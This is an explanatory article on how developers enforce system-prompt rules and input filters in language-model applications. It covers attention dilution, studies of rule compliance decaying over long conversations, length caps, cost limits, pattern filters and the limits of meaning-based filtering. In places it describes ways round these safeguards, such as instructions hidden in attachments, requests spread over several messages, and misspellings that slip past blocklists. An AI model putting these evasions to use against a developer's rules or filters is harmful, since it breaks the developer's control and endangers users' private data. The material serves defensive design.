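# Enforcing system-prompt rules and input filters in language-model applications when input can be any length

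## What a system prompt is and where an application can enforce a rule

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an application's developer places in a language model's input, before anything the user writes. It usually gives the model a role, describes the task and sets rules, such as which subjects to avoid or which records to keep private. The developer builds and runs the application, and is normally separate from both the model's maker, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the application's users.

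The system prompt is only one part of what the model reads, and often a very small part. Users type messages and attach files, and the application may fetch web pages or database records. These inputs are all untrusted text, meaning text the developer did not write. Even an honest supplier's invoice is untrusted, because the developer doesn't control its contents or length.

Suppose a shop's customer-support assistant can read customers' messages and attached files, such as receipts or a warranty, look up an order, and issue a refund. Its system prompt tells it never to reveal the internal notes that staff keep on a customer's account and never to refund more than $100. Ordinary code can check the refund rule by comparing the amount with 100. The notes rule is about what the assistant says, and it could reveal a note in countless different wordings.

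### How a request is assembled

Language models process text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. In Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Other companies' models split text somewhat differently.

When a customer presses "send", the application builds a request containing the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation so far, the text of any attachments, and the new message. The tool definitions briefly describe the functions that the application can run at the model's request, which in the shop's case are the order lookup and the refund. Software on the model provider's side joins these parts into one sequence of tokens. At the joins it inserts role markers, special tokens that label the text that follows as coming from the developer, the user,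 the model or a tool. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and everything earlier in the sequence can influence each new token.

Role markers are the only boundary inside that sequence. An operating system uses hardware to stop one program from overwriting another's memory, but a language model has no such partition between the developer's rules and a customer's attachment. A role marker works only as far as training has taught the model to treat the text after it differently. If the application pastes an attachment into the customer's message, one user marker covers both, and only the wording separates the customer's request from the file's text.

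When a model uses a tool, the application's code carries out the action. To issue a refund, for example, the model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its values, such as an order number and an amount. The application's code reads the call and decides whether to run the function. If it does, it adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

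Each new request usually includes the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) describes applications that make a series of requests, often carrying forward the same instructions, tool definitions and earlier context. OpenAI stores the computation for the repeated part and discounts those tokens by up to 90%. This saves money and time, but the old text still takes up space in the sequence, and the model can still read an instruction buried in an earlier attachment.

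Because the model receives everything in one sequence, untrusted text can compete with the developer's rules. Prompt injection is untrusted text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the developer or the user. In the shop's case, a customer might attach a document without knowing that it contains a passage addressed to the assistant. A jailbreak is a user's own input that gets the model to do what its training or its developer forbids, such as reading out the account notes. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, part of a list of security risks from a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, includes a broader summary of prompt injection that covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and therefore most jailbreaks. The distinction matters to a defender mainly because a filter that reads only what customers type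 will miss an instruction that came in through a file.

### A finite window and text without end

Every request has a length limit because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic counts the model's response as part of the window, along with tool definitions, tool results and any reasoning text the model generates before it answers.

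In late 2026, a context window of about a million tokens is common among leading models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with answers of up to 128,000 tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has the same limits, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList. Google's *Long context* lists a million tokens or more for many Gemini models, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports a million for that November release. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic still lists, has a smaller window of 200,000 tokens.

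By Google's ratio, a million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 English words. A 300-word system prompt makes up one part in 2,000 of a 600,000-word request, and models tend to follow a system prompt's rules less reliably as the text around them grows.

Input is "unbounded" in a different sense, because nothing in the design of a chat application limits how much text will arrive in total. A conversation can always have another turn. Anthropic says that its programming interface normally preserves all previous turns in full, so the context window fills steadily. If the system prompt and tool definitions take up *s* tokens and each turn adds *n*, counting both the message and the answer, the window holds *s + kn* tokens after turn *k*. If the model reprocesses the whole window at each turn, it processes *Ks + nK(K + 1)/2* tokens over *K* turns, which grows with the square of the number of turns.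 With *s* at 2,000 and *n* at 1,000, the window holds 52,000 tokens after the fiftieth turn, but the model has processed 1,375,000 tokens across the fifty requests.

If a filter rereads the whole conversation at every turn, its total work also grows with the square of the conversation's length. A filter that reads only the newest message does far less work, but it can miss a request that a user has spread over several messages, each harmless on its own.

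Tool results are less predictable in length than turns. One call can return a single line or an entire document, and a model working through a long task may make hundreds of calls. Eventually the context window fills up, and the application has to reject, cut or summarise some of the text.

A user who fails to get around a rule in one conversation can open another, or run a script that opens thousands. OWASP treats oversized inputs and high volumes of requests as one class of weakness, and its main concern is service failure and cost. An attacker who exploits pay-per-use pricing can cause what OWASP calls a "denial of wallet". At TrustList's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which double for input when a request passes 272,000 tokens, one request with the maximum input costs about $14.75 before any charge for output. OWASP's remedies include strict limits on input size, quotas on requests per user,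 and timeouts. These also limit how much text an attacker trying to break a rule can put around an instruction and how many attempts they get.

### Rules the model is asked to follow and rules that code enforces

A sentence in a system prompt can only make some answers more likely and others less likely, and the size of that effect depends on the rest of the input. An enforced rule is a check in ordinary code whose result does not depend on how the model responds to the text. For example, a refund function that refuses any amount above 100 will do so however long or persuasive the input is.

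Model makers train their models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and OpenAI sets out that order in its 2024 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models of the time followed this ranking. They put one formatting rule in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, one rule required at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. They applied six such pairs of rules to 100 everyday writing tasks, with each pair tried both ways round, for 1,200 test cases, and used a program to check which rule each answer satisfied. When given only one rule, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule on average 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model.

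Adding a statement that the model must always follow the system prompt's rule helped in some cases. On the short prompts, GPT-4o rose from 47.0% to 63.8%, the best result in the comparison, while a Qwen model rose only from 10.1% to 11.8%. The larger model did not always score higher, since GPT-4o averaged 40.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 45.8%.

These percentages show that the role marker alone did not resolve the conflict, even though the models could usually follow either rule when given alone. They do not estimate how likely a current assistant is to give away account notes. The models are several generations old, and a conflict over sentence counts is a mild test because a user who asks for a short answer is making a reasonable request.

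Even a much better model may sometimes break a rule requested in the system prompt, and repeated requests make at least one failure more likely. If the rule fails on average once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A determined attacker will have a higher chance, because each refusal helps them choose what to try next.

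Code that enforces a rule checks only what the developer thought to specify. "Never refund more than $100" leaves open whether the limit applies to a payment, an order or a customer. A check on each payment would allow two refunds of $60 on the same order. To enforce a limit per order, the code has to add earlier refunds to the new one before it compares the total with the limit. Even a perfect check controls only the payment. The assistant can still tell a customer in writing that a $500 refund is on its way, leaving the shop with an angry customer and possibly a legal dispute.

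The notes rule is harder to enforce. Code can search an answer for the exact words of a note, but it will miss a paraphrase, a translation, or a plain "yes" when the customer guesses right. Deciding whether an answer reveals a note requires judging its meaning, which is the kind of work developers use language models for. So the rule is still worth including in the system prompt, even though the model will sometimes break it. The application can fully prevent the model from repeating the notes by keeping them out of its input, but then the assistant also can't use them, for instance to see that staff have already promised this customer a replacement.

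### Four places to enforce a rule

A developer can add checks at four points on a request's path, and these checks vary in strictness. Some estimate whether text is harmful, so they can flag harmless text or miss harmful text.

| Place | What operates there | The notes rule | The refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Code that counts, searches or trims incoming text | Turns away oversized messages and known suspicious patterns | The same; it cannot tell a fair claim from a false one |
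| Beside the model | A guard model: a separate classifier that labels text going in or out as safe or unsafe | Can hold back an answer that appears to give away a note | Can flag a message that tries to manipulate the assistant into a refund |
| Inside the model | Training that marks instructions apart from data; activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) | Makes the model less likely to obey a request hidden in a file, or detects signs that it is about to | The same |
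| Around its actions | Code that controls which data the model receives and which tool calls take effect | Can keep the notes out of the model's input | Refuses any refund that takes an order's total above $100 |

Input length affects these places differently. A pattern filter, a guard model and an activation probe all check text whose length the sender chooses, and longer text gives them more chances to miss a harmful passage or flag a harmless one. A length cap avoids this by limiting the text, but it also blocks customers who have a good reason to send a long document. The refund check receives only an order number and an amount, not the conversation, so its input is the same size whether the customer wrote ten words or attached a 900-page file.

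## How system-prompt rules lose force as the conversation grows

The shop's rule about staff notes stays unchanged at the top of the model's input while the conversation after it grows. In many tests, models follow a rule less often as this later text gets longer. The size of the drop depends on the model, the rule and the content of the later text, and in some tests there is no drop.

### Attention dilution

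A language model draws on earlier text through a calculation called attention. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The conversion, softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since the weights are all positive and add up to 1, every token that enters the window takes some weight from the others. *AdaRoPE* (2026), a paper on adapting models to long inputs, calls this effect attention dilution.

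Suppose that one token carries the rule, and that its score is 5 points higher than the score of each of *n* other tokens. Its weight is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the rule gets about 13% of the weight when *n* is 1,000, 1.5% when *n* is 10,000 and 0.15% when *n* is 100,000. To keep 13% at 100,000 tokens, the rule would need an advantage of 9.6 points instead of 5.

This calculation is simplified. A real model repeats it in successive layers and in parallel units called attention heads, and some heads may give the rule a far larger advantage. Tokens near the rule can also carry information about it forward. So a weight of 0.15% doesn't mean the model follows the rule 0.15% of the time.

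Model designers can also partly offset dilution by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with length, such as its logarithm. In the toy sum, a logarithmic factor set to 1 at 1,000 tokens would raise the rule's advantage to 8.3 points at 100,000 tokens. The rule's weight would then be about 4%, compared with 0.15% without the factor and 13% at 1,000 tokens. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reports that long-context models widely use some rescaling of this kind, and shows that the right factor depends on how many other tokens score close to the highest one. A thousand tokens of small talk may therefore dilute a rule less than a hundred tokens that look relevant to the task. A guard model built on a language model uses the same calculation, so dilution can affect it too.

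### Eight rules over 25 turns

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models followed formatting rules in 4,416 trials. In each trial, a model investigated a simulated software fault using tools that returned prepared data. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After some routine back-and-forth, the user asked for a long incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Most combinations of model, set-up and request turn had 30 trials.

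The experiment had three arms. The first contained only the conversation. The second added the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third added 20 definitions of roughly similar length that were unrelated to cloud operations or security, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. These are its compliance rates, in percent, in the arm with no added definitions:

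| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with a fixed label | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with a fixed tag | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
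| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% (22 of 30 reports) at turn 5 to 33% (10 of 30) at turn 16, while two of the required outputs stayed at 100%. A developer who monitored this assistant by checking for the incident number would have missed the decline. The decline was mostly in this one prohibition, with a smaller drop for the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions held up fairly well.

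Gamage gives results for individual rules for only four of the models. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth, so requirements can fail too. Nemotron's results rose and fell with no steady trend. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule at any depth in this arm. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether the model broke at least one rule. The rate of such failures rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, but in GPT-4.1 it was 10% at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25.

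Dilution by length explains only part of this. Gamage ran the third arm on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and attributes 62% to 100% of the extra failures in them to the content of the tool definitions. Neither is among the four models with results for individual rules, and Gamage could not inspect attention weights in any of the commercial models, so the cause of Mistral's decline is still unknown.

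The experiment also differs from the shop's case in two ways. First, the model used a tool to read the rules from a file, and the system prompt described only the job. Training gives the system prompt more authority than a tool result, so the same rules might have held better in the system prompt. Second, a ban on bullet points is only a stand-in for a rule about secrets. Models use bullet points in reports by default, and no safety training discourages them. Gamage describes a direct test of rules such as "never reveal API keys" as the next experiment.

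### Models copy their own earlier answers

Breaking a rule once can lead to further violations, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. If the assistant uses bullet points at turn 10 despite a rule against them, they are still in its input at turn 16. The same tendency helps the assistant keep including a required incident number, because every earlier answer contains an example. Gamage acknowledges that this tendency could explain some of the results.

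Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested the effect directly by writing the conversation history themselves. They put one of 28 rules in the user's first message, filled the following turns with questions and answers, and checked whether the model's final answer followed the rule. In one version all the earlier answers followed the rule, in another they all broke it, and in a third the researchers left the answers unchanged.

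Llama 3 70B's compliance fell from 83% in 10-turn conversations to 78% in 50-turn ones when the earlier answers had followed the rule, and from 59% to 16% when they had broken it. Even the 50-turn conversations were short by current standards, averaging less than 5,000 tokens, so the content of the history mattered much more than its length. When the researchers removed the rule and left only the compliant answers, the model's final answer still complied more than half the time.

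The four models in this study are old and fairly small, and none of the rules was in a system prompt. The result still suggests that a developer should treat the first breach as urgent, because once the shop's assistant has told a customer what one staff note says, the conversation contains an example of the assistant reading out notes.

Users can also contradict a rule repeatedly. *IHDec* (2026), which tests how well models prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, found that adherence was worst in multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt twice.

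### Competing tasks and long documents

A model can also miss a rule because the same request gives it many other tasks. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added tasks, such as arithmetic problems or an article to summarise, to prompts that combined a writing task with a formatting rule. Across three models, compliance fell by roughly 2 to 21 percentage points. The largest drop was in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 89.3% to 68.5%, when the prompt included five arithmetic problems.

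Prohibitions held up best in Mittal's tests. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell, while compliance with a rule to end on a set phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1. Mittal suggests that a ban applies at every token, whereas the model has to act on a closing phrase only after hundreds of tokens of other work. The tests included only six examples of each type of rule and used single prompts, not conversations. Still, Mittal's results conflict with Gamage's, so prohibitions may not always fade first. How far a rule goes against the model's habits may matter more than whether it requires or forbids something.

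Long documents also make it harder for the model to find the text it needs. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple retrieval and copying tasks and found that all of them became less reliable as the input grew. In one test, models answered questions about a chat history, and every model family did better when given only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) than when given the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Passages that resembled the right answer but did not answer the question also caused more errors in longer inputs. A supplier's terms and conditions could have the same effect in the shop's case, because they contain many sentences that look like rules about refunds. Chroma did not test whether models follow rules, and its report does not explain the decline.

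More recent models can retrieve facts from longer inputs. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an invented reference work so they couldn't answer from memory. Recall stayed close to perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Near their limits, the models usually failed by refusing to answer, in up to 90% of cases. No model invented a fact when the text did not contain the answer. Refusing is a fairly safe way to fail for the notes rule, but a customer who attaches a 900-page document may get no answer.

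### Results on newer models

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using another model to judge each answer. With a single rule from the user's first message, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. With three rules it fell by 38%, and when the user added the three rules one at a time it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule.

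The averages may exaggerate the effect. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the researchers kept only the most recent part, so some models may have failed to follow a rule that was no longer in their input. Gemini models generally have much larger windows, so the 12% is probably a better guide to what happens when the rule is still in the input.

In another version of the test, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, and then fell faster than before. Replacing the rule did not shorten the conversation history, so a long history does not by itself stop a model from following a rule. Accuracy seems to depend on how much has happened in the conversation since the user stated the rule.

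Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found no decline in shorter conversations of four to ten user turns. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that models satisfied rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last one. Models did much worse when given more formatting rules, fully satisfying 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight attempts, which may have removed some long conversations that would have shown a decline. Their result is also weak evidence about conversations of fifty turns.

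The number of rules in a system prompt also matters. Eliav gave models between 10 and 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules no model produced a response that satisfied them all. A developer who adds a rule after every incident may be weakening the existing ones.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models to play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end of 28 turns, 14 of them the model's own. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found a similar return to default behaviour in three models instructed to be cold, which became steadily warmer over 100 turns.

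A persona is a harder test than most rules because the model has to act against its usual manner in every sentence. But the notes rule also goes against a habit, since a support assistant usually tells customers what is on their account.

The decline may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' behaviour settled at a stable distance from its original goal, but Leins and colleagues saw no levelling within 28 turns. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so developers who use them will have to measure the effect in their own applications.

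### Repeating rules, placing them late and ending sessions

The simplest remedy is for the application's code to reinsert the rules as the conversation goes on. The table compares each method's measured gains with the text it adds.

| Method | Test | Result | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule in every user turn | Robinette and colleagues, Llama 3 70B, unaltered history | Average compliance rose from 54.9% to 66.4% | One copy per turn |
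| Repeat the rule after a breach | Robinette and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Average compliance rose from 46.4% to 77.6% | About 30 tokens per use |
| Repeat the full persona | Leins and colleagues, four models | Drift slowed by 35% to 38% | The whole persona text each time |
| Give a short reminder of the persona | The same | Drift slowed by 22% to 27% | Two sentences each time |
| Correct the specific behaviour that has drifted | The same | Drift slowed by 87% | Two to four sentences each time, written by a monitoring model |
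| Highlight the rule and add a closing reminder | Mittal, three models | Compliance of 90% to 100%, against 68.5% to 87.8% | A heading and one sentence |

None of the methods that Leins and colleagues tried stopped the drift. The gains vary a lot between models. Repeating the rule in every turn had no effect on average for Gemma 7B, the weakest model that Robinette and colleagues tested.

Targeted correction worked best, but it needs a way to detect breaches. Leins and colleagues had four models rate the conversation after every four turns, and one of the four also wrote the corrections. The rating takes far more computation than the few sentences of correction. A program can detect a bullet point, but the shop would need a classifier to detect a leaked note. The wording of a correction also matters. When Robinette and colleagues explained the breach, supplied a corrected answer and restated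 the rule all at once, Gemma 7B did worse on rules about forbidden words, apparently because the correction kept repeating those words. A reminder to the shop's assistant should therefore never quote the note it is meant to protect.

Mittal's result is the main evidence for placing a reminder at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reminder's position. The version with the reminder also highlighted the rule at the top and left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do. The toy sum can't separate these effects because it has no term for position. It does suggest that repetition has limits, since ten copies of the rule among 100,000 other tokens would get only about 1.5% of the weight, compared with 0.15% for one.

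A late reminder can go in the user's message or, if the provider allows one that late in the conversation, in a developer message. Eliav found that, with 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. Putting developer rules in the user's message also weakens security, because the role marker no longer clearly separates them from a customer's imitation of such rules.

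Repeating the rules adds few tokens as long as the copies don't accumulate. A 500-token rule block repeated ten times adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, or half a percent of a million-token window. However, the model processes each copy that stays in the history again with every later request. In the earlier example of fifty turns and 1,375,000 processed tokens, adding a copy every five turns would add 117,500 processed tokens, or about 8.5%. The code can instead attach one copy to the end of each request and leave it out of the saved history. This adds 25,000 tokens over the fifty requests, or 1.8%, and keeps the rules near the point where the model starts to answer.

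Leins and colleagues used this temporary form for their reminders. Ratings held roughly steady in the stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points in those without one. Sending five reminders instead of three reduced the overall decline only slightly.

Ending the session removes the accumulated text. Gamage proposes limiting sessions to the depth at which compliance with a prohibition drops below 50%, which was 10.6 turns, or about 15,000 tokens, for Mistral Large 3. There are no test results for this proposal or for Gamage's other suggestion, repeating the rules before that point. A 50% threshold is far too loose for a rule about private notes, since the assistant would be breaking the rule in half of cases by the time the session ended. The depth depends on what else is in the context window. Gamage gives a limit of 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5, but with the extra tool definitions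 the model's compliance had already fallen to 10% by turn 5.

A limit in tokens is therefore safer than a limit in turns, and it also covers the customer who attaches a very long file to the first message. When the conversation reaches the limit, the code can open a new session with the original system prompt and a few fields from the shop's records, such as the order number and the refund status. The customer may have to explain part of the problem again. A summary of the conversation would avoid this, but it could carry over the old text's influence, and any rules in the summarised text may disappear, as *Governance Decay* (2026) found.

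## Length caps and pattern filters written in code

A length cap, such as a token limit on sessions, is a check in ordinary code that measures text before the model processes it. Code can also search the text for patterns. Both checks are predictable and take little compute, but neither can account for what a message means.

### Setting a length cap

Drupal, a free system for building websites, has a length cap that by default blocks any message longer than 5,000 characters, according to Drupal's *Input Length Limit Guardrail*. Its settings cover most of the choices a developer faces when capping length. The developer can change the limit, count tokens instead of characters, count the whole conversation instead of the last message, and rewrite the notice that users see.

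Characters are easy to count, but models' limits and prices are set in tokens. By Google's ratio, a token of English averages about four characters, so 5,000 characters are about 1,250 tokens. Unusual symbols and some other languages can take many more tokens per character. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, build each token from one or more bytes. A character takes at most four bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, so with such a tokenizer 5,000 characters are at most 20,000 tokens, 16 times the English average. A developer who needs a firm limit is therefore better off counting tokens directly.

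An exact token count requires the model's own tokenizer. Drupal's token setting takes a model name and defaults to GPT-4, which is several generations old. Claude and Gemini models split text differently, so the result would only be an estimate for them. A count of the messages also leaves out the role markers, the system prompt and the tool definitions. A developer can allow for these errors by setting the cap somewhat below the real limit.

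Whether a cap applies to each message or to the whole conversation matters more than whether it counts characters or tokens. Under Drupal's default, a customer could send fifty messages of 5,000 characters each, adding 250,000 characters to the conversation without exceeding the cap. The other setting limits the total across all messages. Drupal's example sets that limit at 1,000 tokens and asks users who exceed it to start a new session. The shop would need a much higher limit, because each turn in the earlier fifty-turn example added about 1,000 tokens, so a customer would hit this one on the second message.

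Attachments and tool results need their own checks unless their text is already in the messages that the cap counts. File size is a poor guide to text length. A photographed receipt may be several megabytes but contain only fifty words, while a small compressed file can unpack into millions of words. The application should check tool results after the function returns them and before passing them to the model.

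The check has to run on the developer's server, because users control their own browsers and can send requests without the web page. The shop's code could proceed in this order:

1. Refuse any request above a set number of bytes, before reading all of it.
2. Extract the text from attachments, stopping at a fixed limit.
3. Assemble the full request and count its tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
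4. Call the model only if the count is within the cap.

The byte check is crude, but it protects the later steps, because unpacking and tokenizing a huge file also take memory and processor time. OWASP's example scenarios include a single oversized input that slows or crashes an application this way.

Drupal's standard notice shows the length of the user's input and the maximum, so a customer who has pasted in a whole warranty knows how much to remove. Publishing the limit weakens security only slightly, because anyone can find it in a few attempts. Some applications cut or summarise long text instead of refusing it, which creates other problems.

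### Limits on cost and volume

A length cap limits the money, time and memory needed to read one request. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices used earlier, 10,000 tokens of input cost about 8 cents, compared with $14.75 for the largest input the model accepts. The answer needs a separate limit, because a short prompt can produce a very long answer.

A cap can also keep input within the lengths the developer has tested. If the shop measured its filters' error rates on requests of up to 8,000 tokens, an 8,000-token cap stops customers from sending anything longer than the test cases. Without the cap, the shop would have to guess how the filters perform on a 900-page file.

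Total token use depends on the number of requests as well as their length. Fifty requests of 100 tokens each use 5,000 tokens, but fifty of 922,000 tokens each use 46.1 million. A quota on requests therefore does little to control cost unless each request also has a length cap. OWASP's 2025 advice combines the two limits and adds measures for busy systems, such as limiting the number of queued actions and keeping part of the service running under heavy load.

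OWASP (2026) published the next edition of the list on 3 August, drawing on thousands of recorded security incidents. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the entry now focuses on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation for almost nothing. OWASP no longer considers counting requests enough, and calls for token counting, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it exceeds a limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the older advice to set a quota for each source of requests still stands.

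The higher rank mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. According to Invicti, their votes made up three-quarters of the score and the incident records made up the rest.

Billing alerts are a weak substitute for a spending cap. *Who Cares About LLM costs?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns that cloud billing data can arrive weeks late, after the provider has already charged for the requests, so the application must check the budget before each call. It can calculate the most a call can cost by multiplying the counted input and the maximum output by their prices and adding the results. It reserves that amount from the user's budget, or refuses the call if too little is left, and releases the unused part once the provider reports the actual usage. Without the reservation, a script could send many requests at once and have each one checked against the same unspent budget.

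### What a length cap misses

A length cap mainly stops attacks that depend on length, such as burying an instruction in a huge document or filling a conversation until the system prompt has less effect on the model. No workable cap would block a short harmful request, such as a customer asking in fewer than ten words what the staff notes say.

A low cap also blocks messages from honest customers. The shop could base the cap on its own records, for example by setting it at the length that 99% of past messages stayed under. At 10,000 messages a day, that cap would still block about 100, many of them from people with complicated complaints and long paperwork. To block fewer of these, the shop can keep the chat box at 5,000 characters and allow far more for attachments, as long as the application gives text from attachments less power to trigger actions.

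### Searching for patterns

The simplest pattern filter is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that the code looks for. A regular expression matches any string that fits a pattern, such as 16 digits with or without spaces between them. The shop could use that expression to catch most payment card numbers that customers enter by mistake, before the text reaches the model.

A pattern search finds a listed phrase at the end of a million tokens as reliably as in a ten-word message, whereas a language model may give the same phrase little weight. But false alarms become more likely as the input gets longer. If one harmless page in 1,000 contains a match, and matches on different pages are independent, a one-page letter has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900-page file has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%.

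Some regular-expression software can also become extremely slow because it tries possible matches one after another. With a badly written pattern, each extra character can double the work. A length cap hardly helps, because thirty extra characters are enough to multiply the work by about a billion. Software built on finite automata avoids this problem because its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

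The same visible text can also have several encodings. In Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, an "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode also contains wide copies of the Latin letters for East Asian typesetting. A search for one version will miss the others, so the code should first normalise the text, which converts such variants to a single form. The more thorough versions of normalisation lose information, for example by turning 5² into 52, so the code should search a normalised copy and pass the original to the model. Normalisation does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so matching those requires a separate table of look-alikes.

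None of this preparation deals with rewording. If the shop blocks the phrase "staff note", the filter would stop the harmless message "your staff noted the wrong address" but pass one asking what employees have written about the account. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out that even a misspelling can get a banned word past a simple filter in a form that readers still understand. A longer list of blocked phrases catches more reworded requests but also blocks more harmless messages.

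### Fixed formats and free text

Filters written in code work much better when the input has a fixed format. If the shop's order numbers have eight digits, the code can accept only the 100 million possible eight-digit strings. An eight-digit field has no room for an instruction to the model. The code can then look up the number and confirm that the order belongs to the customer.

| Input | What code can check | What remains open |
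|---|---|---|
| Order number | It has eight digits and belongs to this customer | Whether the complaint is justified |
| Refund amount | It is a positive number and keeps the order's total within $100 | Whether the customer deserves the refund |
| Reason for return | It is one of the choices on a menu | Whether the customer chose truthfully |
| Free-text message | Its length, its encoding and any listed patterns | What the customer is asking for |

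Developers can extend this approach to whole requests. Glukhov and colleagues describe a method called Prompt Templates, in which the application accepts only requests that fit an approved sentence with gaps. An email assistant, for example, might have one template for scheduling a meeting, with gaps for the people, date and time. A classifier chooses the template closest to what the user wrote. The developer can test every template in advance because there are few of them. The application can store the words that fill the gaps apart from the template, so that a model selecting the next action receives only the template.

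The classifier may still choose the wrong template, but it cannot produce a request outside the approved set. However, the application also refuses many harmless requests because no template fits them. Glukhov and colleagues note that if all inputs came from fixed templates and the model always gave the same answer to the same input, a lookup table could replace the model. The shop's customers with unusual problems would still need help from a person.

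Each gap also needs its own format. A date or an order number is easy to check, but a gap labelled "describe the problem" lets users enter free text again.

### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic filters, which check a text's form, from semantic filters, which check its content. They argue that no semantic filter can classify every possible text correctly.

The proof by Glukhov and colleagues concerns text that describes a program. A developer might want to block every program that would delete a user's files. For any program *P* that deletes nothing, someone could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files if and only if *P* finishes, so a perfect filter would have to determine whether every such *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers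 it correctly in every case. Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends undecidability to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter on its answers exists exactly when the rule is decidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable. For an undecidable rule, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a perfect filter, which Turing's result rules out.

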